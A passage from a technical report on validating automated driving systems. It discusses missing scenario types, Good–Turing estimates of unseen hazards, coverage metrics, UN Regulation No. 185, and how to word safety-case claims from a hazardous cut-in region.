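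The parameters omit other factors altogether, such as rain, a second vehicle or a sensor fault. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s². A vehicle that starts to brake one second after the lane change begins would then avoid contact in the first published cut-in, which requires 3.7 m/s², but not in the second, which requires 5.6 m/s².

Whole types of scenario can be missing too. A cut-in scenario always contains a car that cuts in, so it cannot show whether the vehicle sometimes brakes for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 treats such unintended braking by an emergency braking system as hazardous behaviour. Engineers compile catalogues of scenario types to avoid such omissions, but the catalogues are also incomplete. One new object can be enough to challenge a driving system. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a kangaroo in *Did We Test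 All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*

The order of events can also create a hazard. An ADS may handle a cut-in and a sudden stop separately, but fail when the car ahead stops before the ADS has restored its following distance after the cut-in. Ten types of event can form 1,000 different sequences of three, not counting differences in timing.

Once engineers have thought of a factor, they can add it as a parameter and run the extra tests, but it is harder to think of every combination of factors that matters. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the vehicle must stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any ADS will have encountered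 people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour here depends on whether the pole is fixed.

### Two failures on the road

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled its vehicles the following month to change the software.

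A typical pedestrian scenario lacks both decisive features of this accident. The scenario that Fremont and colleagues took to a test track, for example, has no other car that could hit the pedestrian first and no parameter for where the pedestrian lies after a collision. A simulation that ends at impact cannot show the dragging.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of its driverless taxis because some of them had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A scenario for passing a stationary vehicle might vary the vehicle's position and size and the taxi's speed. These values can be identical whether a bus has its stop sign folded away or extended, which requires the taxi to wait. If the taxi passes the bus anyway and no child steps into the road, the usual safety metrics would still count the run as safe, because the taxi never comes close to hitting anyone.

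### Estimating how often something new will appear

Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but engineers can estimate how often driving will produce a new type of event. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) traces to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. It puts the chance that the next observation is of a new type at about

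(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

The derivation assumes that the observations are independent and that type i has the same probability pᵢ in each.

1. The probability that n observations all miss type i and the next one is of that type is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.
2. The sum of this expression over all types is the expected chance that observation n + 1 is of a new type. Call it M.
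3. The probability that type i occurs exactly once in n + 1 observations is (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because its single occurrence can be in any of the n + 1 places.
4. The sum over all types is the expected number of types seen once, and it equals (n + 1)M. Dividing by n + 1 therefore gives M.

*Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, states the same identity. It adds that engineers who have only n observations and divide by n are strictly estimating the chance of seeing something new after n − 1 observations, not after n. With thousands of observations, the difference is negligible.

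Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 traffic conflicts, and engineers sort them into types, adding a new type whenever none fits. If 24 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next conflict is of a new type is about 24/2,000, or 1.2 per cent. If the fleet meets a conflict every 50 km, it will meet a new type about every 4,200 km.

The same reasoning applies to types that engineers have rarely seen. The types seen once have a combined probability of about twice the number of types seen twice, divided by the number of observations. If 15 types have occurred twice, that is 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent. Counting the types never seen as well, about 2.7 per cent of future conflicts will be of a type that the engineers have seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine-learning systems in general, estimating how often a system will meet conditions for which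 it has too few examples.

Most new types will probably be harmless. *STADS* (2018), which applies the estimate to software testing, therefore treats it as an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new error. Similarly, the chance that the fleet's next conflict reveals a new type of hazard is at most about 1.2 per cent.

### When the estimate misleads

The Good–Turing estimate works only if engineers can add new types to the list. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared 17,000 recorded traffic scenes from six American cities with 18 fixed patterns, such as a car following another. At most 18 patterns can have occurred exactly once, so the estimate cannot exceed 18/17,000, or 0.11 per cent, however varied the traffic is. Yet the patterns accounted for only 62 per cent of the road users across these scenes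 and a smaller simulated set.

The estimate can also be far too high when one observation contains many new types. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose tests each run many pieces of code. After 99 tests, four pieces have run only once, and the estimate is 0.04. The next test enters a rarely used part of the program, which raises the number of such pieces to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. Engineers could count drives in the same way, since a single drive past a street festival may produce a dozen new types.

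A directed search causes an error in the opposite, more dangerous direction. Suppose 1,000 random simulations reveal ten types of failure, each once, so the estimate is 1 per cent. The search then runs another 1,000 tests close to those failures and finds every type again. No type has now occurred only once, so the estimate drops to zero, although the search has covered no new region. The derivation no longer applies, because earlier results determined which tests came next.

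Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They studied tools that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs and build new inputs from the more successful earlier ones. Estimators that assume independent tests substantially understated the remaining risk. A tester who trusted them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level they reported. These results concern ordinary software, but a failure-region search also bases new tests on earlier results, so engineers should not apply such estimators to it. They can apply them to separate random tests, though these reveal only the types of failure that the scenario can produce. To estimate what the scenario leaves out, engineers need recordings of ordinary driving.

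### Many rare surprises

Even with suitable data, the estimate is less useful if hazards have a heavy tail, meaning that many types of hazard are each extremely rare but together common. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two hypothetical vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles, or about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing.

| | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
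|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average occurrences of each kind in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen exactly once (expected) | 0.05 | 990 |
| Good–Turing estimate for the next surprise | 0.005% | 99% |

Koopman gives the first two rows, and the others follow from them. Fixing everything seen in testing makes the first vehicle almost free of surprises but barely improves the second, as in the earlier example of 1,000 rare faults. The Good–Turing estimate correctly distinguishes the two cases but provides no way to fix the second.

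When the distribution of hazard types has a heavy tail, more data only slowly reduces the chance of meeting a new type. If the probability of each type falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common type is a hundredth as common as the first, that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so engineers need a hundred times as much data to reduce it to a tenth.

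The estimate also leaves out severity. If only 0.1 per cent of conflicts are of unseen types, but these do on average 1,000 times as much harm as conflicts of known types, the unseen types account for half of all the harm.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail of driving hazards is. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that the random variation in how both people and automated vehicles drive follows a power law, a typical heavy-tailed curve. This makes a heavy tail of hazards more plausible, but extreme versions of familiar behaviour differ from new types of situation.

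### Is the catalogue of scenario types complete?

Hauer and colleagues proposed a rule for when to stop collecting driving data. They compared the task to the coupon collector's problem, in which a collector buys random football stickers until the album is full.

1. Engineers sort their recordings into scenario types and calculate how common each type is.
2. They add an imaginary type that they have not seen, and choose a probability for it.
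3. A computer draws scenarios at random until it has seen every type, including the imaginary one. It repeats this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99 per cent of cases.
4. If the engineers have more recordings than that and no new type has turned up, they treat the catalogue as complete down to the chosen probability.

For a motorway catalogue with 45 scenario types, Hauer and colleagues calculated that engineers need 46,561 scenarios to rule out a missing type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios. Ruling out a type ten times rarer would take about 513,000. The frequencies in this example were invented, as they were in two of the other three examples.

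If the imaginary type is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation is hardly necessary, because the formula for random tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives almost the same answer, about 46,000 scenarios for a type that makes up one in 10,000. The rule therefore depends mainly on the probability that engineers choose, and Hauer and colleagues admit that choosing it in advance is difficult. Even a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios would occur ten times a day in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each meet 100 scenarios a day.

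The result also applies only to traffic like that in the recordings. Hauer and colleagues write that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains.

Other researchers measure completeness without imagining a missing type of scenario. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues asked in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019) how engineers can tell whether they have collected enough field data. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) measures how well a collection of scenarios covers the ODD, and how well it covers the driving data behind it. The two measures can reveal different gaps. A collection based on summer recordings may cover all its data but omit the snow that the ODD allows. Another may include every condition in the ODD but leave out a manoeuvre that drivers in the recordings often make.

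In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found no agreed value for how much coverage is enough. They consider it "probably impossible" to describe scenarios completely enough to include every real influence. Even with infinitely more data, full coverage may be out of reach. They conclude that none of the ten approaches, including scenario-based testing, can fully replace driving on real roads, though their ratings of the approaches are their own judgement.

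The advantage of road driving is that it needs no list of types. Under the simplest rule they derive from ISO 21448, a vehicle must cover a distance of

−ln(α)/A

without a single hazardous event, where A is the acceptable rate of events and α is the accepted chance that a vehicle with a higher rate passes. If one event per 10 million km is acceptable and α is 5 per cent, the vehicle must drive 30 million km. The test includes hazards that nobody has thought of, provided that the route is representative. But if one event occurs, the vehicle fails, and after a modification the engineers have to start again.

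### Comparing tests with recorded traffic

Engineers can at least look for situations that occur on the road but not in their tests. Mühlenstädt and Bause represented each traffic scene as a graph, with points for road users and lines showing who is ahead of, beside or facing whom. An algorithm checked each graph for 18 patterns. They compared 17,000 recorded scenes with 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA.

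| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A car moves out of the lane ahead, at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection, three vehicles | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One car follows another, nobody else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

Simulated traffic can also contain a pattern but at the wrong speeds. In scenes with one car ahead and another alongside, the neighbouring car rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s in the simulation, although this speed was common in the recordings. Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the simulated traffic with their own script, so these gaps do not necessarily affect other tests in CARLA.

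The 18 patterns can reveal only gaps that someone has already defined. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of 95 types of conflict and trains a model to recognise them with little computation, using data that the vehicle's perception software already produces. The model may still find none of the 95 types in a scene with a completely new kind of conflict, just as in an uneventful scene.

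Mühlenstädt and Bause also tried a method that needs no list. They trained a neural network to convert each scene into a set of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. Engineers could then search for recorded scenes with no close match among the simulated ones. So far, the evidence that this works is mainly plots and example pairs. Each scene also covers only a single moment, and the researchers leave sequences of events to future work.

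*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) starts from risks instead of recorded patterns. Hüger asked a language model for conditions in which a camera might miss pedestrians, then reviewed its suggestions and kept six that simple measurements could identify, such as darkness, glare and a pedestrian close to a vehicle. His protocol, RISC, scores each image for risk based on these conditions and selects the highest-scoring images for testing.

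From 1,000 street images, Hüger selected 200 at random and 200 by risk. A risky condition and a pedestrian whom the detector missed appeared together in 34 per cent of the random images and 98.5 per cent of those selected by risk. Most of this increase comes from requiring a risky condition, because 634 of the 1,000 images had a risk score of zero and could not count. A random sample could therefore reach only about 37 per cent on average, even if the detector missed a pedestrian in every risky image.

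The protocol is more useful to a safety argument for its requirement that engineers report which risky conditions the tests barely cover. In Hüger's data, only two of the 1,000 images were dark and three had glare, so the results provide almost no evidence about either condition. A good report would also state that Hüger dropped pedestrians at crossings, a condition the language model had suggested, because his measurements could not identify it reliably.

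### What field monitoring adds

After a vehicle's release, the manufacturer can observe it in real traffic, with weather, road users and sequences of events that the scenarios left out. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires such monitoring, which includes checking the estimate of residual risk that the manufacturer made at release. Suppose the manufacturer based that estimate on the fleet meeting a new type of conflict every 4,200 km, but the fleet meets one every 1,000 km. Then either the scenario catalogue was less complete than the manufacturer thought, or traffic has changed.

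This evidence comes late because the public is already exposed to the hazard when the fleet first encounters it. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 200 km a day covers 200,000 km daily, so a hazard that occurs once in 10 million km will appear about every 50 days. If engineers need 30 days to diagnose it and release a repair, and the fleet keeps driving, there is a 45 per cent chance that the hazard will occur again before the repair is released. A larger fleet would encounter the hazard sooner, but would also be more likely to encounter it again before the repair.

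Engineers can gain time by treating the first harmless occurrence as seriously as an accident, as Koopman recommends, but only if someone notices it. Driverless taxis request help from remote staff in unfamiliar situations, and these requests are a natural source of monitoring data. However, Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in such situations. A taxi that drives past a school bus without detecting its mistake will not request help, so engineers also need to review a random sample of apparently normal drives and take reports from outsiders seriously.

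Knowing about a failure does not guarantee a quick repair either. Koopman cites a March 2026 news article about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses.

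## Writing a safety claim from a found region

A manufacturer has to apply for approval before it knows every hazard. It has to state what its tests show, and an assessor decides whether the evidence supports each statement. Statements based on a hazardous region can range in scope from a single simulated run to the whole vehicle.

### What assessors ask for

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for approving an ADS, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules contain common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying treaty six months to object to No. 185. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them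 object.

The two texts have the same technical basis but different legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will bind the jurisdictions that apply it, probably including the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they will recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it. A country that finds it cannot adopt it tells the forum why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

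Both texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this with a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after release than on fixed pass/fail tests. The quality of the manufacturer's claims therefore matters more than it would under a fixed test.

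Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of No. 185 most relevant to a scenario search. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in how manufacturers read those paragraphs.

- **Scenario selection (7.3.2.14).** The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those where the ADS must start a fallback, and how it explores the parameter space.
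- **Coverage targets (7.3.2.16(a)).** Its test plans give the methodology, metrics and targets that it uses to determine reasonable coverage of the ODD.
- **Combined evidence (8.3.2.1.2).** The assessor checks whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case.
- **Reasonable coverage (8.3.1.4(g)).** The test evidence has to cover foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area of operation, including conditions at and beyond the edges of the ODD.

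A correction to the draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, repeats the requirement on scenario selection. Foretellix also writes that miles driven are not evidence under the Regulation. However, it quotes no paragraph to support this, and road tests are one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors combine.

A failure-region search is one way to explore a parameter space, so a manufacturer could cite it under the first of these paragraphs. But none of the quoted paragraphs sets a figure for sufficient coverage. The manufacturer chooses a metric and a target, and the assessor judges whether they are reasonable. US carmakers object to this in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments re* (2026) on the draft Global Technical Regulation. They complain that the draft provides no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation and could create a testing obligation with no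 defined end. They also point out that nobody has defined in measurable terms what a competent and careful driver would achieve.

The guidance on the Regulation may narrow this freedom a little. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by four related items: the operating environment, the ADS's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). By this standard, even a perfect map of the cut-in scenario would cover only one type of scenario in one environment.

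In another proposal, the Commission encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the proposal removes earlier references to statistical methods for setting the sample size. Manufacturers would therefore have to supply the statistical argument themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may not adopt the guidance until March 2027, about two months after No. 185 is due to take effect.

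Assessors may also test the claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal by SAE International that would let assessors request scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the parameter ranges. For the cut-in, an assessor might ask what happens when the automated vehicle drives at 36 m/s instead of 30. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a Commission proposal under which assessors could run their own confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. Assessors who make such checks are unlikely to accept a claim that omits the values its tests held fixed.

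Other standards call for similar evidence. ISO 34502 describes a process for evaluating an ADS through scenarios on limited-access highways, which would include the motorway cut-in. The standard does not cover misuse, cybersecurity or the interaction between people and the system, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the manufacturer set the pass and fail criteria.

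Since 2022, the EU has had its own approval rules, which require documentation that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) addresses scenario coverage and safety targets in separate appendices. In March 2026, the Commission amended the rules to bring their definitions closer to the UN's and to add validation through selected scenarios for automated valet parking.

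Approval under any of these rules is a judgement on the evidence available at the time. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN texts as the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

### Six claims from the cut-in region

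The table lists six claims, from weakest to strongest, that a manufacturer might want to make after finding the region in Wu and colleagues' cut-in scenario.

| | Claim | Does the published study support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ADS fails in at least one simulated cut-in. | Yes |
| 2 | The failures fill a particular box to a stated accuracy. | Yes, in this simulator |
| 3 | The failures share one cause. | No, it shows late braking in two cases |
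| 4 | The failures add at most a stated risk per kilometre. | No, it has no traffic data |
| 5 | The scenario contains no other hazardous region above a stated size. | Largely, thanks to the grid of 27,000 runs |
| 6 | The ADS is acceptably safe in its ODD. | No, and the region counts against it |

A manufacturer does not have to establish these in order. For example, it can limit the risk from a region whose cause it does not know.

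### Claims about the simulator

The first claim needs little more than a careful record. Engineers should rerun the case several times and note the versions of the ADS and the simulator. They should also avoid the word "collision" unless there was one, because a run can exceed the study's limit for DNDA, the drivable-area metric, without a collision. A suitable wording is:

> In Virtual Test Drive, the ADS started at 30 m/s and exceeded a DNDA score of 0.8 when a car 31.48 m ahead, travelling at 23.53 m/s, took 2.96 seconds to move into the ADS's lane.

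The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the real vehicle would behave as it did in the simulator. The claim names the simulator, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. To extend the claim to the real vehicle, the manufacturer needs track runs or evidence that the simulator is accurate for close cut-ins. The University of York's guidance on testing also requires engineers to validate a simulation before it can contribute significantly to a safety case.

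The published volume score of 0.911 is too vague for the second claim because it combines two errors. A box with that score might leave out 18 per cent of the hazardous variants, or include all of them along with some safe ones. Only the first error would lead a manufacturer to call hazardous variants safe.

Engineers can separate the two errors with new random tests. Suppose they run 300 inside the box and 300 in a band around it, and 285 of the first group fail but none of the second. They could then write:

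> In this simulator, 92 to 97 per cent of cut-ins inside the box are hazardous, compared with at most 1 per cent of those in the surrounding band. Each figure holds at 95 per cent confidence.

This wording holds even if the region isn't really a box, but only under the conditions that the study held fixed. A reader could easily assume that the box stays in the same place when those conditions change, so the claim should give the automated vehicle's speed of 30 m/s and the three seconds before the lane change along with the limits of the box.

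### The claim of one cause

To support a claim about the whole region, engineers need to correct the suspected fault and rerun a random sample of, for example, 59 failures. Even if the hazard disappears in every run, a strong correction may be hiding a second fault. Suppose the vehicle also has the weak brake controller from the earlier example, limited to 4 m/s², and engineers correct only the late recognition, so that the vehicle brakes half a second after the lane change begins. Avoiding contact then takes a constant deceleration of 2.4 m/s² in the first published case and 3.6 m/s² in the second. Both are below the limit, so both runs could pass with the brake fault still present. The hazard might reappear in a cut-in with a larger speed difference.

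The assumption most likely to fail is thus that a successful correction has identified the only fault. A claim about the correction is safer:

> Braking half a second after the start of the lane change removed the hazard in all 59 failures chosen at random from the region. At 95 per cent confidence, the same braking would leave at most 5 per cent of the region's failures hazardous.

To claim a single cause, the manufacturer should also use the recorded messages between modules to show that the delay arose in the same module each time and that the other modules worked as specified.

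### The claim about risk per kilometre

A manufacturer can put an upper limit on the risk by treating every cut-in that falls in the region as a failure and estimating how often such cut-ins occur. It then does not need to model the exposure of every variant.

1. Engineers enlarge the box by a margin, so that errors in its edges are unlikely to leave hazardous variants outside.
2. They count the cut-ins in recorded traffic that fall inside the enlarged box.
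3. They replace this count with an upper limit that allows for chance, and divide it by the distance recorded.

Suppose they have recordings of 3 million km of motorway driving at about 30 m/s, with nine cut-ins in the enlarged box. If such cut-ins occur independently, the long-run average for that distance is at most 15.7, at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 million km by 15.7 gives about 191,000 km. The claim might read:

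> In traffic similar to the recorded traffic, at speeds of about 30 m/s, the ADS will encounter a cut-in from this region at most once per 190,000 km on average, at 95 per cent confidence.

This is a limit on how often the vehicle encounters the hazard. To get a limit on injuries, the engineers would also have to estimate how likely each encounter is to hurt someone.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the ADS will meet traffic like the traffic in the recordings. Engineers found the region with the automated vehicle's speed fixed at 30 m/s, so they cannot place a cut-in recorded at 25 m/s in it. Unless the search also varies that speed, the claim covers only the part of each journey driven at about 30 m/s.

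### The claim that no other region exists

Wu and colleagues have unusually good evidence here because any box-shaped region at least 2.8 m, 0.35 m/s and 0.035 seconds wide must contain at least one point of their grid of 27,000 cut-ins. A thin region that runs diagonally between the points could still be missed.

The argument also assumes that a single run reveals whether a point is hazardous. If the vehicle fails in only 30 per cent of runs inside a small region, a region with a single grid point would escape 70 per cent of the time. A region twice as wide in every direction contains at least eight points, and all eight would pass only 6 per cent of the time. If engineers have repeated some of the runs and found that the results vary, they should therefore claim the larger size:

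> Within the tested ranges and under the fixed conditions, the grid would probably have revealed any other box-shaped hazardous region at least 5.6 m, 0.7 m/s and 0.07 seconds wide.

Most manufacturers will not have such a grid. They can instead state the upper limit from new random tests, such as 0.11 per cent of the parameter space after 2,750 tests without a new failure. Neither wording should refer to "cut-ins" in general, because the evidence covers only three parameters.

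### The claim that the ADS is acceptably safe

The strongest claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD). This claim needs evidence from every type of scenario in the ODD, from track and road tests, and from recorded driving that could reveal situations missing from the scenarios. It also needs a stated criterion for "acceptably safe", such as a maximum injury rate or the performance of a careful driver, so that the claim can be tested.

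The list of hazards is the most likely weak point in a safety claim. According to the University of York's guidance, simulation and related methods are useful for showing that a system copes with known triggering conditions but less suitable for arguing that it will cope with unknown ones, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

A wording that allows for unknown hazards is longer than manufacturers may like:

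> The manufacturer has reduced the risk from every hazard it has identified in the ODD to an acceptable level. It estimates that the total remaining risk, including an allowance for unidentified hazards, is within the stated limit, and will check this estimate against driving after release.

The cut-in study covers a single scenario, so it could supply only a small part of the evidence for such a claim.

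### The region's place in the safety case

A safety case usually divides its top claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* provides patterns for this, which are reusable outlines of an argument. For a motorway ADS, part of the structure might look like this:

- The ADS is acceptably safe in its ODD (claim 6).
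  - The risk from cut-ins is acceptable.
    - The manufacturer has repaired each known region or shown that its risk is tolerable (claims 2, 3 and 4).
    - The scenario has no other region above a stated size (claim 5).
    - The simulator is accurate enough for close cut-ins.
  - The risk from each other type of scenario is acceptable.
  - The risk from situations outside the scenarios is acceptable.
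  - The manufacturer will detect and deal with new hazards after release.

The first claim, that a failure exists, gives a reason to doubt one of these claims, the one about cut-ins, and supports none of them. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater. The claim about cut-ins and the top claim, which depends on it, are unsupported while the region is open, meaning that nobody has repaired the failures, excluded them through a restriction or shown that their risk is tolerable.

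An unresolved hazardous region still counts against a safety claim, even if the vehicle drives safely elsewhere. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, propose scoring how well the evidence supports each claim. Reviewers can use these scores to find weak parts of an argument, but the manufacturer should not average them to judge the top claim, because excellent evidence for nineteen types of scenario does not show that the twentieth is safe.

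The upper limit on risk shows how much of the total accepted risk one region could account for. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one injury collision per 10 million km for all hazards together. A limit of 15.7 hazardous cut-ins per 3 million km means there could be about 52 in 10 million km. If one in 52 injured someone, this region alone would account for all the accepted risk. The manufacturer would have to show that injuries are much rarer than that, collect more recordings to lower the limit, or repair the fault.

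Collisions that no competent and careful driver could have avoided still add to this risk, but they do not show that the ADS performs worse than such a driver. The safety case should therefore list them separately, with the driver model the manufacturer used to classify them.

If the manufacturer lowers the vehicle's maximum speed to deal with the cut-in, the region stays open until a new search at the lower speed supports closing it.

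### What a software change reopens

After a software change, the manufacturer needs a reason to apply the old results to the new version. For five kinds of change, the table shows which claims the manufacturer should re-examine and which evidence it can usually keep.

| Change | Claims to re-examine | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS recognises cut-ins sooner | 1 to 6 | Traffic recordings, checks of the simulator |
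| The ADS keeps a longer distance to the car ahead | 1 to 6 | Checks of the simulator |
| Engineers correct an error in the simulator's brake model | 1 to 6 | Traffic recordings |
| Close cut-ins become more common in traffic | 4 and 6 | Map of the region, analysis of the cause |
| The manufacturer extends the ODD to wet roads | 6, with new searches for wet roads | Claims 1 to 5 for dry roads |

Less of the evidence can be kept in the second row than in the first because a longer following distance can change the exposure. Someone must therefore check how other drivers behave around the new version before reusing the recordings.

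Some updates, such as a change to the parking function, should not affect cut-ins. Engineers can check this by running 300 random cut-ins on both versions. If no result changes, at most 1 per cent of the parameter space has a different outcome, at 95 per cent confidence. They should add variants near the edge of the old region, where a small change in timing is most likely to turn a safe run into a hazardous one. If the simulator gives varying results, they also need to run the old version twice to see how many results differ without a software change.

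Regulators also want to avoid unnecessary repetition. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a document on approval rules for software updates, including those under No. 185, and says the document calls for avoiding duplicate tests where possible. The summary also describes a mandatory software identification number for updates after registration, under UN Regulation No. 156. Manufacturers could attach this number to every claim and test result in the safety case, so that an assessor can see which evidence comes from an older version.
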